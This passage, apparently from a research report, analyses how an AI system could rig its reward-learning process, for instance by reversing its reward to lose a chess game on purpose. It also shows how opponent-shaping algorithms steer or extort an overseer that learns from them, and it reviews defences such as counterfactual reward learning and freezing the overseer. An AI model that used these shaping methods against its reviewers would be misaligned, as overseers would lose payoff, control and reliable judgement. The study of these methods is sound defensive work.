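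An agent that acts optimally under an unriggable process never sacrifices reward in this way. The paper also proves a converse, that for every riggable process, one can replace the candidate reward functions with others, while keeping the structure of the process, so that the optimal policy does sacrifice reward with certainty. Whether a riggable process causes this harm can therefore depend on the candidate reward functions.

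#### Why unriggable is not enough

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because the average of e(h) depends only on how likely each environment is. But some unriggable processes can still be influenced. Suppose each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. Whichever parent the child asks, the expected reward function is half R_B and half R_D, so the process is unriggable. But if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", which reward function applies depends on whom the child asks as well as on the environment, so the process is influenceable. If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, and asking either of them reveals which reward function applies.

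The paper shows how much harm this can do with an example from chess. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent is supposed to be rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. White and black are still equally likely to be the rewarded side, so the process is unriggable, but the agent will reverse the reward because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. An overseer that monitored only the average strictness of its standards would miss a reversal like this.

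If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable equivalent with the same expected reward function after every complete history. The two processes lead to the same optimal behaviour, so an uninfluenceable equivalent of the chess process would also make the agent lose on purpose. Facts about the environment determine the reward function in an uninfluenceable process, but they may not be the facts the designers had in mind.

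### Learning from what would have happened

The paper also describes a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. An agent told to maximise the reward that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago cannot change the contents, but an agent told to maximise the reward that will be in the envelope in an hour can write its own. Designers can instead tell the agent to maximise the reward that would have been in the envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write a message, but it gains nothing, because the message is no evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

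To apply this idea, the designers choose a default policy π₀ and define

P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) · P(R | h, ρ)

The agent then learns the reward function that the original process would have produced if the agent had followed π₀.

The paper compares this counterfactual agent with an ordinary one in a small grid world. The father stands one square from the agent, and the mother stands two squares away on the other side. Money is worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward. An ordinary agent that asks neither parent treats the two careers as equally likely to be right. The default policy is to go to the mother, so her answer counts as the correct one. The table gives each agent's reward by that standard.

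| What the agent knows in advance | Ordinary agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both parents will say "doctor" | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The parents agree, but on an unknown answer | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the ordinary agent knows that the mother will say "banker", it still walks to her and asks, because only her actual answer makes the easier goal official. When it knows that both parents will say "doctor", it avoids them and takes the money. When the answers are independent, it asks the father, who is closer, although only the mother's answer counts.

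The comparison favours the counterfactual agent, since its default policy defines the correct answer. The agents also know the probability of each environment. A real overseer would have to estimate what its reviewers would have concluded without the system, which is especially hard for kinds of work that only the system produces. The paper also acknowledges that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it is running. Designers therefore have to decide a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent", and any mistake in those decisions stays in the process.

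*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) places a related requirement on the system's training instead of on the overseer. Training must be "consequence-invariant", so that it doesn't reward a predictor for the downstream effects of its predictions. The predictor itself doesn't have to be invariant, and almost certainly won't be at the start of training. An invariant predictor isn't necessarily a good one, because a predictor that always gives the same answer can be invariant.

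### When interaction changes the judge

A process can be uninfluenceable only if there is a fact for the overseer to discover. The main objection is that people's judgements are partly shaped by their interactions, including those with the system. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* models this by letting a person's reward function change over time in response to what the system does. In one example, Bob at first rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100, but he rates it at +100 once he believes them. A system that maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step will convert him if the interaction lasts at least three steps, because it loses 100 once and gains 100 at every later step.

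A developer could freeze Bob's initial reward function, which prevents the conversion if he starts out as a sceptic. But if he already believes the theories when the developer learns his reward function, the system will keep showing them to him, and will win him back if he changes his mind. The paper calls this reward lock-in. Periodically retraining the reward model may not help, because Bob would still believe the theories and ask for more of them.

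A fixed reward function doesn't always stop the system from changing the person either. In another example, Derek dreams of being a poet but would dislike the life. A system that maximises his initial reward function will encourage him to become a poet, and he will then rate each step at −10. The counterfactual method fails here too, because without the system Derek would have kept dreaming of being a poet.

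The paper compares eight objectives for such situations and finds that each one either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious objective allows a policy only if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as inaction. In Bob's case, only inaction meets this condition.

How strong this objection is depends on what the overseer judges. Whether code leaks customer data doesn't depend on what reviewers are used to, so an overseer can in principle learn it from evidence the system doesn't control. But whether code is readable, or a risk is acceptable, depends partly on reviewers' habits, which may change as they work with the system.

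*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that AI systems should follow legitimate changes in people's moral judgements and may ignore others. A change can be legitimate if it comes from people working out what they think. Developers might give judgements different weights when they change for this reason, but random variation calls for training methods that tolerate noisy feedback. Developers therefore have to find out why the judgements changed before choosing a remedy.

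Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reply more directly to the work on influenceable reward functions. They argue that AI systems inevitably influence people and that influence isn't bad in itself, so a criterion that often recommends inaction is of little use. In their proposal, a system pursues its best estimate of a person's well-being, subject to limits on how it may change the person. For example, let D_t measure how strongly the person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values conflict at time t. A policy is acceptable only if

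Σ_t γ^t · D_t ≤ ε

where γ is a discount factor and ε is the amount of conflict that the designers tolerate. A further limit concerns regret: the person, looking back with their final preferences, should not be too dissatisfied with what happened.

The regret test would not protect Bob, because after his conversion he would approve of having been converted. The test also needs a limit on how far the system may shift a person's preferences or beliefs, which Kanwal and Tran also propose. They present the scheme as a starting point rather than a complete theory. The system would have to infer people's preferences and beliefs from what they do and say, and somebody would have to choose each tolerance.

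In code review, a limit on influence would cap how far the agent's work may move the reviewers' standards. To enforce it, a company would need to know how those standards would have changed without the agent. The rise in approval that Yu and colleagues found doesn't show this. A comparison group that reviewed only code written by people could help separate the agents' influence from the effects of reviewing itself.

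## Simulations of shapers against learners that do not defend themselves

A naive learner has no commitment, delay or special learning rule to protect it. Several research groups have had naive learners play repeated games against shapers. Their results give an idea of how much an undefended overseer could lose and what a system would need to steer it.

### One step of look-ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) derived a shaping rule called LOLA in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. A LOLA player maximises the payoff it will get after its opponent's next update, instead of its current payoff.

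Let U be the system's payoff and V the overseer's. A naive overseer follows its own gradient, so its next step is

Δy = e · ∂V/∂y

where e is the size of the step. The system wants to make U(x, y + Δy) large. For a small step, this is approximately

U(x, y) + Δy · ∂U/∂y

A change in x affects U directly. It also affects Δy, because the overseer's gradient depends on x. The system therefore follows

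∂U/∂x + e · (∂²V/∂x∂y) · (∂U/∂y)

This resembles the total derivative, but the second term (the shaping term) counts only the effect of x on the overseer's next step, instead of its whole reaction. (Foerster and colleagues leave out one further term, which is zero once the overseer has settled.)

In the game with x and y, ∂²V/∂x∂y is −1 and ∂U/∂y is −x, so the shaping term is ex, which pushes x up. The system's full gradient is 1 − 2x − y + ex. With the overseer at its best response, y = (1 − x)/2, this gradient is zero at

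x = 0.5 / (1.5 − e)

| Look-ahead step e | x | y | System gets | Overseer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 0.25 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.120 | 0.090 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| 0.75 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.111 | 0.028 |

At e = 0.5, a single step takes a naive overseer exactly to its best response. The system then accounts for the overseer's full reaction and settles at the leader's choice of 1/2, while the overseer's payoff falls from 0.111 to 0.0625. At e = 0.75, the system overestimates the reaction and pushes x too far. It earns no more than at the Nash equilibrium, but the overseer loses three quarters of its payoff, so a shaper that misjudges the reaction can do more harm than an accurate one.

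*COLA* (2022) calls e the look-ahead rate, the learning rate that the shaper assumes its opponent has, which may differ from the real one. In this game, the resting point depends only on the assumed rate, so learning slowly protects an overseer only if the system uses the overseer's true rate. With e = 0.01, x rises only to 0.336 and the overseer keeps 0.110. But a system that assumes a rate of 0.5 will reach x = 1/2 however slowly the overseer learns.

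Predicting the overseer's next step isn't enough for the system. Foerster and colleagues contrast LOLA with an earlier method that predicted the opponent's next update and best-responded to it. A player using that method would still settle at 1/3 in the game with x and y, because once the overseer has stopped moving, the player correctly predicts that y will stay where it is.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

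Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player either cooperates or defects. Each cell of the table gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Defect | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Defecting gives a player a higher payoff in any single round, whatever the other player does, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When the game is repeated, a player can base its choice on earlier rounds. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. In the simulations, each player's strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

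Two naive learners ended up defecting and averaged −1.99 each. When a LOLA player replaced one of them, it averaged −1.28 and the remaining naive learner −1.54. The shaper gained more, but the naive learner also did better than against a player that didn't steer it, so this shaping did no harm by the standard used to judge defences.

Foerster and colleagues also ran a tournament in which LOLA played against other learning algorithms and had the highest average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma. One opponent, "Win or Learn Fast", changes its learning rate depending on whether it is winning or losing. This didn't keep LOLA from coming first, but an average over all opponents doesn't show how much this one lost.

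### Learning to shape by trial and error

LOLA requires the opponent's payoffs and learning rule, and it accounts for only one update ahead. Lu and colleagues removed both restrictions with Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS). In its inner loop, the two players play an episode, the opponent updates by its own rule, and the shaper's network sets how the shaper will play the next episode. A trial consists of 100 such episodes. After each trial, the outer loop adjusts the network to raise the shaper's total payoff over a trial, and a new trial begins with a fresh opponent.

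Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) simplified M-FOS in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*. M-FOS uses one network to play and another to decide how to play. Their version, Shaper, uses a single network whose memory carries over between episodes and resets at the start of each trial. The memory therefore covers both the current episode and how the opponent has changed over the trial.

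In both M-FOS and Shaper, the shaper learns more slowly than its opponent. In their simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, the opponent updates 100 times for each update of the shaper, so the shaper compares its payoffs only after the opponent has reacted. Under the theorems on learning speed, the slower player becomes the leader in this condition. But the leader in those theorems keeps the same choice for a whole epoch, whereas M-FOS and Shaper can change their behaviour from one episode to the next. They learn a plan for steering the opponent over many slow updates, but they can carry it out as fast as the opponent learns.

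Khan and colleagues' results show how much this adds. They compared the two methods with an earlier one, the Good Shepherd, which also updates only between trials but remembers at most the previous round. It therefore plays one fixed strategy throughout a trial, as a Stackelberg leader does. Each cell gives the average payoff of the player named on the left, followed by that of its naive opponent.

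| Player | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −2.0, −2.0 | 0.0, 0.0 |
| Good Shepherd | −1.0, −1.3 | 0.0, 0.0 |
| M-FOS | −0.6, −2.3 | 0.8, −0.8 |
| Shaper | −0.1, −2.8 | 0.9, −0.9 |

The Good Shepherd gained nothing at matching pennies, where the Stackelberg value is zero, and in the prisoner's dilemma its opponent did better than it would against another naive learner. The opponent lost only to the shapers that changed their behaviour during the trial. No-swap-regret rules are meant to prevent the kind of gain those shapers made, so an overseer with such a rule should in the long run be closer to the second row than to the last.

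### How the shaper extorts a learner

Lu and colleagues found that M-FOS, playing the prisoner's dilemma against a naive learner, begins with tit-for-tat until the learner has become cooperative. It then alternates between defecting and rewarding cooperation just enough to keep the learner cooperating. In their version of the game, M-FOS averaged −0.51 and the naive learner −2.14. A player that always defects never gets less than −2 per round, so the learner would have done better by not learning and defecting throughout.

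This suggests that the learner was too slow, since each update moved it only part of the way to its best response. Lu and colleagues tested M-FOS against a much faster learner, which saw the shaper's next policy in advance and took a thousand gradient steps towards the best response to it. M-FOS still averaged −0.71. Its policy came close to an extortion strategy of a kind that William Press and Freeman Dyson had discovered in 2012. Such a strategy ties the two players' payoffs together along a straight line, so that the other player can raise its own payoff only by cooperating, which raises the extortioner's payoff by more. (How people react to extortion is a separate question.)

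The fast learner averaged between −2 and −1.58, no worse than two naive learners do against each other. The upper bound follows from the payoff table, since if one player averages −0.71, the other can average at most −1.58. The lower bound holds because a true best response can't earn less than −2 when always defecting is an option. Speed didn't prevent the extortion, and the shaper took most of the benefit of cooperation, but speed did keep the learner from falling below the payoff for mutual defection.

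That limit comes from the prisoner's dilemma, where one player cannot leave another who responds well worse off than under mutual defection. In the game with x and y, the system could reduce the overseer's payoff to zero by choosing x = 1, and even an overseer that best-responds at once ends up below its equilibrium payoff. How much a fast overseer can lose therefore depends on how far the system could push its payoff below what it would get without steering.

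### Other games

In the game of chicken, two drivers head for each other and each decides whether to swerve. Lu and colleagues gave each driver 0 if both swerve and −100 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. Against naive learners, M-FOS averaged 0.97 and LOLA 0.94, while the learners lost about 1 per round. LOLA's one step of look-ahead is nearly enough here, because a learner facing a shaper that goes straight learns to swerve and cannot do better by changing.

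Anticipating the learner's next step is not enough in matching pennies, where LOLA averaged only 0.02. Because that step will exploit any departure from playing heads and tails equally often, LOLA drifts towards the equilibrium, while M-FOS keeps changing its strategy.

Both groups also used the Coin Game, in which two players walk around a small grid collecting coins of two colours. A player earns 1 point for any coin, but if it is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. In Lu and colleagues' runs, M-FOS scored 44.26 and its opponent −24.62, whereas two ordinary reinforcement learners scored 4.25 each. Khan and colleagues later found that this game is a poor test of shaping. A practised player could stop a beginner from learning anything just by reaching the coins first, so some of the beginner's loss may reflect a difference in skill. The positions on the grid also often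 reveal what a player has just done, so the Good Shepherd, which has no memory, did as well as Shaper.

Khan and colleagues built a harder game on an 8-by-8 grid, where each player sees only part of the grid. The players collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins and then meet to play a prisoner's dilemma. A player holding one cooperate coin and three defect coins cooperates with 25 percent probability. Two naive learners each scored 5.56 per episode. When Shaper replaced one of them, it scored 22.44 and the remaining learner scored 21.49.

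Shaper achieved this by picking up most of the coins early in the trial, especially the defect coins. The learner therefore found mainly cooperate coins, earned some reward from them, and came to prefer them. The shaper influenced what the learner experienced rather than its rewards for a given choice, and the learner's earnings rose almost fourfold. A coding agent might similarly influence a reviewer, for better or worse, through the kinds of request it sends in the first weeks.

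More experience with the shaper didn't necessarily help the learner. When Khan and colleagues extended the Coin Game to 5,000 episodes, the learner's average score fell from −3.35 to −4.84. In the game on the larger grid, the learner's score changed little.

### Shaping between language models

Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted these methods to language models with an algorithm called ShapeLLM. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model. Each received a description of the game and its payoffs and answered with a single letter. A trial consisted of five episodes of 20 rounds each. The naive learner saw the outcome of the previous round and updated after every episode. The shaper also saw how often each outcome had occurred so far in the trial, and it updated only after each trial.

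The prisoner's dilemma now gave each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. A player who defected alone got 4 and the other got 0. In chicken, each driver got 2 if both swerved and −5 if neither did. If only one swerved, that driver got 1 and the other got 3. The last row of the table is a prisoner's dilemma in which the shaper, but not the learner, gets 6 for mutual cooperation.

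| Game | Two naive learners, each | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, shaper prefers cooperation | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the learner lost nine tenths of its payoff. The shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally reduced it gradually to almost nothing. In the last row, the learner had the same payoffs and learned the same way, but it nearly tripled its payoff. An overseer that knew only that a system was steering it could not tell which of the two results to expect.

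Garcia Segura and colleagues repeated the experiments under several conditions to find out what the result depended on:

- They started the learner with a probability of cooperating of roughly 75, 50 or 25 percent. The shaper averaged at least 3.95 in each case, though it had to cooperate for longer with the less cooperative learners.
- They presented the payoffs as a table, which reduced the shaper's average to 3.50 and left the learner with 0.53. Listing the actions in the opposite order gave 3.99 and 0.02. In that version both models began by cooperating almost every time, and the researchers had to add a bonus for trying other actions before the shaper discovered that it could defect.
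- They tested the trained pairs in games of 50 and 100 rounds, with almost no change.
- They gave one of two naive learners a running count of the outcomes in the current episode, to check whether the shaper's advantage came from seeing more. In the prisoner's dilemma both still got 1.00. In chicken the better-informed player seemed to benefit, but the advantage went to its opponent when different action letters changed how the opponent started.

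The learning rates also help to distinguish updating infrequently from taking small steps. In the main runs of the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, the shaper's learning rate was a tenth of the learner's. In matching pennies it was more than twice the learner's, and the shaper still won almost every round. In all three games, the shaper updated once per trial, based on the total it had earned while the learner was changing.

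### What happens when the learner stops

A frozen learner has stopped updating, so the system can no longer shape it and can only best-respond to its fixed behaviour. Khan and colleagues tested this in the prisoner's dilemma by stopping the naive learner's updates after two episodes, which had not happened during Shaper's training. Shaper detected the change from the course of play. It defected against learners that had stopped in a defecting state and exploited those that had stopped in a cooperative one by defecting every time. A shaper without memory of earlier episodes kept its old strategy.

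Shaper averaged −0.8 against the frozen learners, compared with −0.1 against learners that kept updating. The learners' average rose from −2.8 to −2.0, which is what two naive learners get, so on average freezing removed the harm that shaping had done. But individual results varied widely, and a learner frozen in full cooperation gets −3 in every round from then on.

Garcia Segura and colleagues measured the language-model scores in 100 games after training, when the learner was no longer adapting. The learner could have scored at least 1 per round by always defecting, so its score of 0.10 means that it kept cooperating with a model that almost always defected. Freezing the learner after training preserved the behavior that the shaper had induced.

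In the game with x and y, if the overseer keeps y fixed, the system picks x = (1 − y)/2 and the overseer gets y(1 − y)/2.

| Overseer | x | y | System gets | Overseer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps learning from a shaper | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| Frozen at 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0.141 | 0.094 |
| Frozen at 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Frozen at 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |

An overseer that stops learning at the Nash equilibrium keeps its payoff of 0.111. If it stops after a shaper has pushed y down to 1/4, it gets 0.094, which is 16 percent less but still 50 percent more than if it had kept learning. The system held x at 1/2 only to keep y low, so once y is fixed, the system lowers x to 3/8 and both players gain.

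Any frozen y between 1/3 and 2/3 gives the overseer at least the Nash payoff, and any y between about 0.15 and 0.85 is better than following a shaper. These ranges are wide because the game's payoffs change gradually. But at y = 0.1 the overseer gets only 0.045 while the system gets 0.2025, and a frozen overseer cannot learn from experience to correct the mistake. A developer who freezes an overseer should therefore do so before the system can influence it, or go back to an earlier version, and needs independent evidence that the frozen standard is sound.

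### What the shapers had to work with

The shapers practised far more than most systems could on a real overseer. Khan and colleagues' settings for the prisoner's dilemma specify 5,000 generations of 1,000 candidate shapers, which makes at least 5 million trials, each with a new learner that updates 100 times. No system can restart a human reviewer in this way. Repeated training runs against fresh copies of an automated overseer would come closer. So would an agent that works with thousands of reviewers at once, if its reward covers the months in which each reviewer's habits change.

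Practice on one learner can also carry over to others. Khan and colleagues tested their trained shapers on new naive learners with different starting points, so the shapers had not just memorised one opponent. But the new learners used the same kind of update, and a reviewer may learn quite differently from any model of reviewers that a system has practised on. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested each shaper only with the learner it had trained with.

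The games were also much simpler than oversight. Most offered two actions, and in the matrix games M-FOS could read the opponent's current policy directly, including how it would react to moves that hadn't occurred, whereas a coding agent sees only a reviewer's decisions and comments. But the naive learners always received their true payoffs, so the simulations leave out the harm from defects an overseer never discovers.

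These simulations also provide little evidence about slow overseers. Lu and colleagues tested a very fast learner, but none of these papers reports how a naive learner's losses change as it learns more slowly. M-FOS and Shaper maximise their payoff over a fixed number of updates, so they could gain less within a trial from a learner that changed only slightly in each update. A designer could lengthen the trials, but this would take more computation, and the shaper would go through more episodes before receiving its reward.

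## Simulations of learners that anticipate being shaped

An overseer can also use a shaper's methods. If both players in the game with x and y follow Foerster and colleagues' LOLA formula with a look-ahead step of 0.5, the system's gradient is 1 − 2x − y + x/2 and the overseer's is 1 − x − 2y + y/2. Both are zero at x = y = 0.4, where each player gets 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The overseer does better than the 0.0625 it gets as a naive learner facing a shaper, but worse than the 0.111 it would get if neither player steered.

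### When each player expects the other to give way

A LOLA player assumes that its opponent is a naive learner. At x = y = 0.4, the system keeps x high because it expects the overseer to respond by lowering y, and the overseer keeps y high because it expects the system to lower x. Both predictions are wrong, which researchers call LOLA's inconsistency.

The original formula understates the conflict because it leaves out the term e · (∂²U/∂x∂y) · (∂V/∂y), which adjusts the system's own gradient for the step it expects the overseer to take. The term matters here because a LOLA overseer, unlike a naive one, settles where its ordinary gradient isn't zero. With the term included and e = 0.5, the system's gradient becomes 1/2 − x, whatever y is. The system and the overseer therefore both choose the leader's 1/2. The shared factor 1 − x − y is then zero, so both get nothing.

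*Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) calls such behaviour "arrogant" and illustrates it with two riders facing opposite ways on a tandem. They pedal with forces x and y, and their losses are (x + y)² − 2x and (x + y)² − 2y. The first term penalises them for working against each other, and the second reflects that pedalling forwards is easier. Naive learners settle where x + y = 1. With a look-ahead step of 0.1, the LOLA formula gives x + y = 4/3. If the riders start with equal forces, each ends up with a loss of 0.44 under LOLA, compared with 0 under naive learning.

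The damage can be much larger in the game of chicken, where each driver scores −100 in a crash. Lu and colleagues found that two LOLA players averaged −85.96, as each drove straight on to try to make the other swerve.

### Anticipating the other player without trying to shape it

Letcher and colleagues attribute the problem to the shaping term. Without it, LOLA becomes LookAhead, which Zhang and Lesser published in 2010. LookAhead predicts the opponent's next step but does not account for its own influence on that step. It gives an attacker no advantage in the game with x and y, but it is useful for defence.

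Suppose the overseer uses LookAhead with a step of 0.5. It predicts that the system will move to its best response, (1 − y)/2, regardless of the current x. The overseer's gradient is then 1/2 − 3y/2, which doesn't depend on x, so the overseer settles at y = 1/3 whatever the system does.

The next table gives the overseer's payoff under four updates, all with a step of 0.5. The LOLA system uses the original formula. The system in the last column has learned how this overseer actually reacts and chooses the x that gives it the highest payoff.

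| Overseer's update | System does not steer | System uses LOLA | System has learned the overseer's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own gradient | 0.111 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| LOLA, original formula | 0.125 | 0.080 | 0.056 |
| LOLA with the omitted term | 0.125 | 0.083 | 0.125 |
| LookAhead | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.111 |

If the system has learned to lead the overseer, an overseer using the original LOLA formula does worse than a naive learner because it reacts to x even more strongly. The last two updates protect the overseer by making y independent of x. A LOLA system can still harm a LookAhead overseer by mistakenly pushing x up, but this also lowers the system's own payoff from 0.111 to 0.099, so training that compares actual payoffs would discourage it.

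A LookAhead overseer resembles one that has frozen its standard at 1/3, but it can still respond to real changes. If the 1 in the shared factor becomes another number a, and the overseer learns this from a source the system can't influence, it moves to y = a/3. But this protection depends on the step size. With a step of 0.25, y again depends on x, and a system that has learned to lead reduces the overseer to 0.090. The overseer also has to know the system's payoffs to predict its next move.

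Letcher and colleagues wanted to keep LOLA's ability to bring about cooperation, which LookAhead lacks. Their Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) multiplies the shaping term by a number p between 0 (LookAhead) and 1 (LOLA), and recomputes p at every update. It reduces p if shaping would oppose the LookAhead direction too strongly. When the players' ordinary gradients are small, it also limits p to their squared length, so shaping fades as the players approach a resting point.

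Players who all use SOS with small enough steps provably converge to a stable resting point of the original game if they start near one. In the game with x and y, two SOS players near 1/3 would therefore settle there and get 0.111 each. In the experiments, SOS always did better than LOLA in the tandem game and learned tit-for-tat about as well as LOLA in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

This guarantee is of limited use to an overseer. SOS calculates a single p from every player's gradients and assumes that every player applies it, so the guarantee does not cover a system that keeps shaping at full strength.

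### Anticipating the anticipator

Another way to correct LOLA's false assumption is second-order LOLA, which assumes that the opponent uses LOLA too. But if both players use second-order LOLA, that assumption is also false. Third-order LOLA assumes a second-order opponent, so it has the same problem when both players use it, and so on for each higher order. This regress is the most common theoretical objection to shaping-aware learning.

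The following results are for two players of the same order. They come from solving the game with x and y at successive orders, using a step of 0.5 and including the omitted term.

| Order | What each player assumes about the other | Each chooses | Each gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | It stands still | 0.333 | 0.111 |
| 1 | It is naive | 0.500 | 0 |
| 2 | It is first-order | 0.300 | 0.120 |
| 3 | It is second-order | 0.417 | 0.069 |
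| 4 | It is third-order | 0.306 | 0.119 |
| 5 | It is fourth-order | 0.375 | 0.094 |
| Limit | It reasons as the player does | 0.333 | 0.111 |

The results swing above and below the Nash payoff before converging to it, but they don't converge in every game. *COLA* proves that in the tandem game with a look-ahead step of 1, each additional order roughly doubles the planned move. At x = y = 0.5, where naive learners would not move, the planned moves at orders 0 to 3 are 0, 4, 12 and 28.

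Reasoning one level deeper than the opponent doesn't necessarily help either. If a first-order system meets a second-order overseer, the system chooses 1/2 whatever the overseer does. The overseer predicts this correctly, gives way by choosing y = 1/4 and gets 0.0625, the same as a naive overseer would. If the overseer is first-order and the system second-order, the overseer gets 0.125. The lower-order player gets more because it doesn't react, just as the car buyer in Schelling's example gained by limiting her own options. Anticipating a system's behaviour therefore protects an overseer only if the overseer responds in a way that makes steering unprofitable.

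*COLA* avoids the regress by looking directly for a pair of update rules in which each player predicts the other's update correctly. If f and g are the moves of the system and the overseer, and e is the step, the conditions are

f = e · d/dx U(x, y + g)

g = e · d/dy V(x + f, y)

Here f and g depend on x and y. The researchers trained two neural networks to make both equations hold as closely as possible over a wide range of choices. In the tandem game with a step of 1, training reduced the error almost to zero, while sixth-order LOLA had an error of 131,072. In the prisoner's dilemma with the same step, an error of about 1 remained.

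For the game with x and y and e = 0.5, the only linear solution is f = 1/3 − x and g = 1/3 − y. Neither player's move depends on the other's choice, so the players settle at the Nash equilibrium and neither can shape the other. This result depends on the game and the step size. In the tandem game, consistent players can still leave every stable resting point and behave arrogantly, which disproved an earlier conjecture that inconsistency caused this behaviour.

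In the ultimatum game, one player can offer to split 10 dollars equally or to keep 8 and give away 2. The other can reject the unequal offer, in which case both get nothing. A responder who considers only the current offer accepts 2 dollars. With large look-ahead steps, *COLA* was the only method tested that reliably led to the equal split. With small steps, every method ended with the unequal one. An overseer that rejects acceptable but careless work is in the responder's position, because it gives something up now and benefits only if the system changes its behaviour.

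### What the overseer has to know about the system

*COLA* assumes that each player knows the other's payoffs, parameters and gradients. This is unrealistic for two companies bargaining with each other, but less so for a developer, who may have access to the trained system's weights, reward and learning algorithm. Even with this access, the developer would have to predict how updates to a large model change its behaviour, and the model may have goals that its training reward doesn't describe. The system usually knows much less about the developer.

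The size of a learning step can depend on how a program stores its choices, so knowing the learning rule may not be enough to predict an update. Suppose the overseer's program stores w = 2y instead of y. A gradient step of 0.5 in w then moves y only as far as a step of 0.125 in y would. A system that accounts for this settles at x = 0.364 instead of 0.5, although the game hasn't changed. Zhao and others addressed this in 2022 with POLA (proximal learning with opponent-learning awareness), which limits how much each update changes the player's behaviour, not how much it changes the stored parameters. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) note in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* that this makes the method independent of the parametrisation. POLA solves a technical problem with predicting updates, but an overseer would still need to know what the system is trying to achieve.

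### Facing a shaper that has had more practice

The M-FOS experiments test more directly whether anticipating updates protects a learner, because Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS against LOLA as well as against naive learners. The two training methods were PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best candidates and varies them. The table shows what each kind of learner averaged per round against the resulting shaper.

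| Game | How M-FOS was trained | Naive learner gets | LOLA gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | PPO | −2.14 | −1.02 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Genetic algorithm | −1.69 | −2.09 |
| Matching pennies | PPO | −0.20 | −0.19 |
| Matching pennies | Genetic algorithm | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Chicken | PPO | −1.03 | 0.87 |
| Chicken | Genetic algorithm | −1.03 | 0.91 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, LOLA seems to be a good defence against the shaper trained with PPO but a bad one against the shaper trained with the genetic algorithm. The second result matters more for security, because an overseer has to withstand the best attack a system can find. M-FOS's best average was lower against LOLA (−0.73) than against a naive learner (−0.51), but LOLA still averaged less than the −2 it could have guaranteed by always defecting.

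In chicken, the learner that committed first to driving straight won, regardless of which had the better model of learning. After a single update, LOLA usually drove straight, and M-FOS learned to swerve. LOLA could commit first because M-FOS started each trial with a random policy. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS choose its opening policy, M-FOS averaged 0.5 and LOLA −1.5.

M-FOS needs far more practice and computation than LOLA. If the system can get both and the overseer can't, looking one step ahead, as LOLA does, gives the overseer little protection. But a developer usually controls the system's training, and could let the overseer practise first or limit the system's access to copies of the overseer.

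A shaper's extra computation also has to weigh the effects of its actions correctly. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) introduces COALA-PG, a method for shaping learners that update on a batch of games at once. One action by the shaper has only a small effect on such an update, but the update then changes the learner's play in every game. COALA-PG counts all these later effects, whereas M-FOS gives too much weight to the current game. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma experiments, with players that remembered long histories, COALA-PG extorted naive learners, while M-FOS failed to shape them properly. COALA-PG agents also steered M-FOS agents into cooperating.

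### How mutual extortion can turn into cooperation

Two shapers can do well against each other, unlike the two LOLA drivers. Two M-FOS players averaged −1.01 each in the prisoner's dilemma, almost exactly the payoff for constant cooperation. In the Coin Game, they scored 20.56 each, nearly five times as much as two ordinary reinforcement learners. To get these results, Lu and colleagues first trained M-FOS only against naive learners and then gradually replaced these with other M-FOS players.

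Meulemans and colleagues explain why this order works. Practice with naive learners teaches a player to extort. When two players with such strategies meet, each earns more by cooperating further, so their strategies become cooperative. Shapers learned to cooperate with one another in groups that also contained naive learners, but fell back into defection in groups made up only of shapers, because they no longer met anyone whose learning they could observe and influence.

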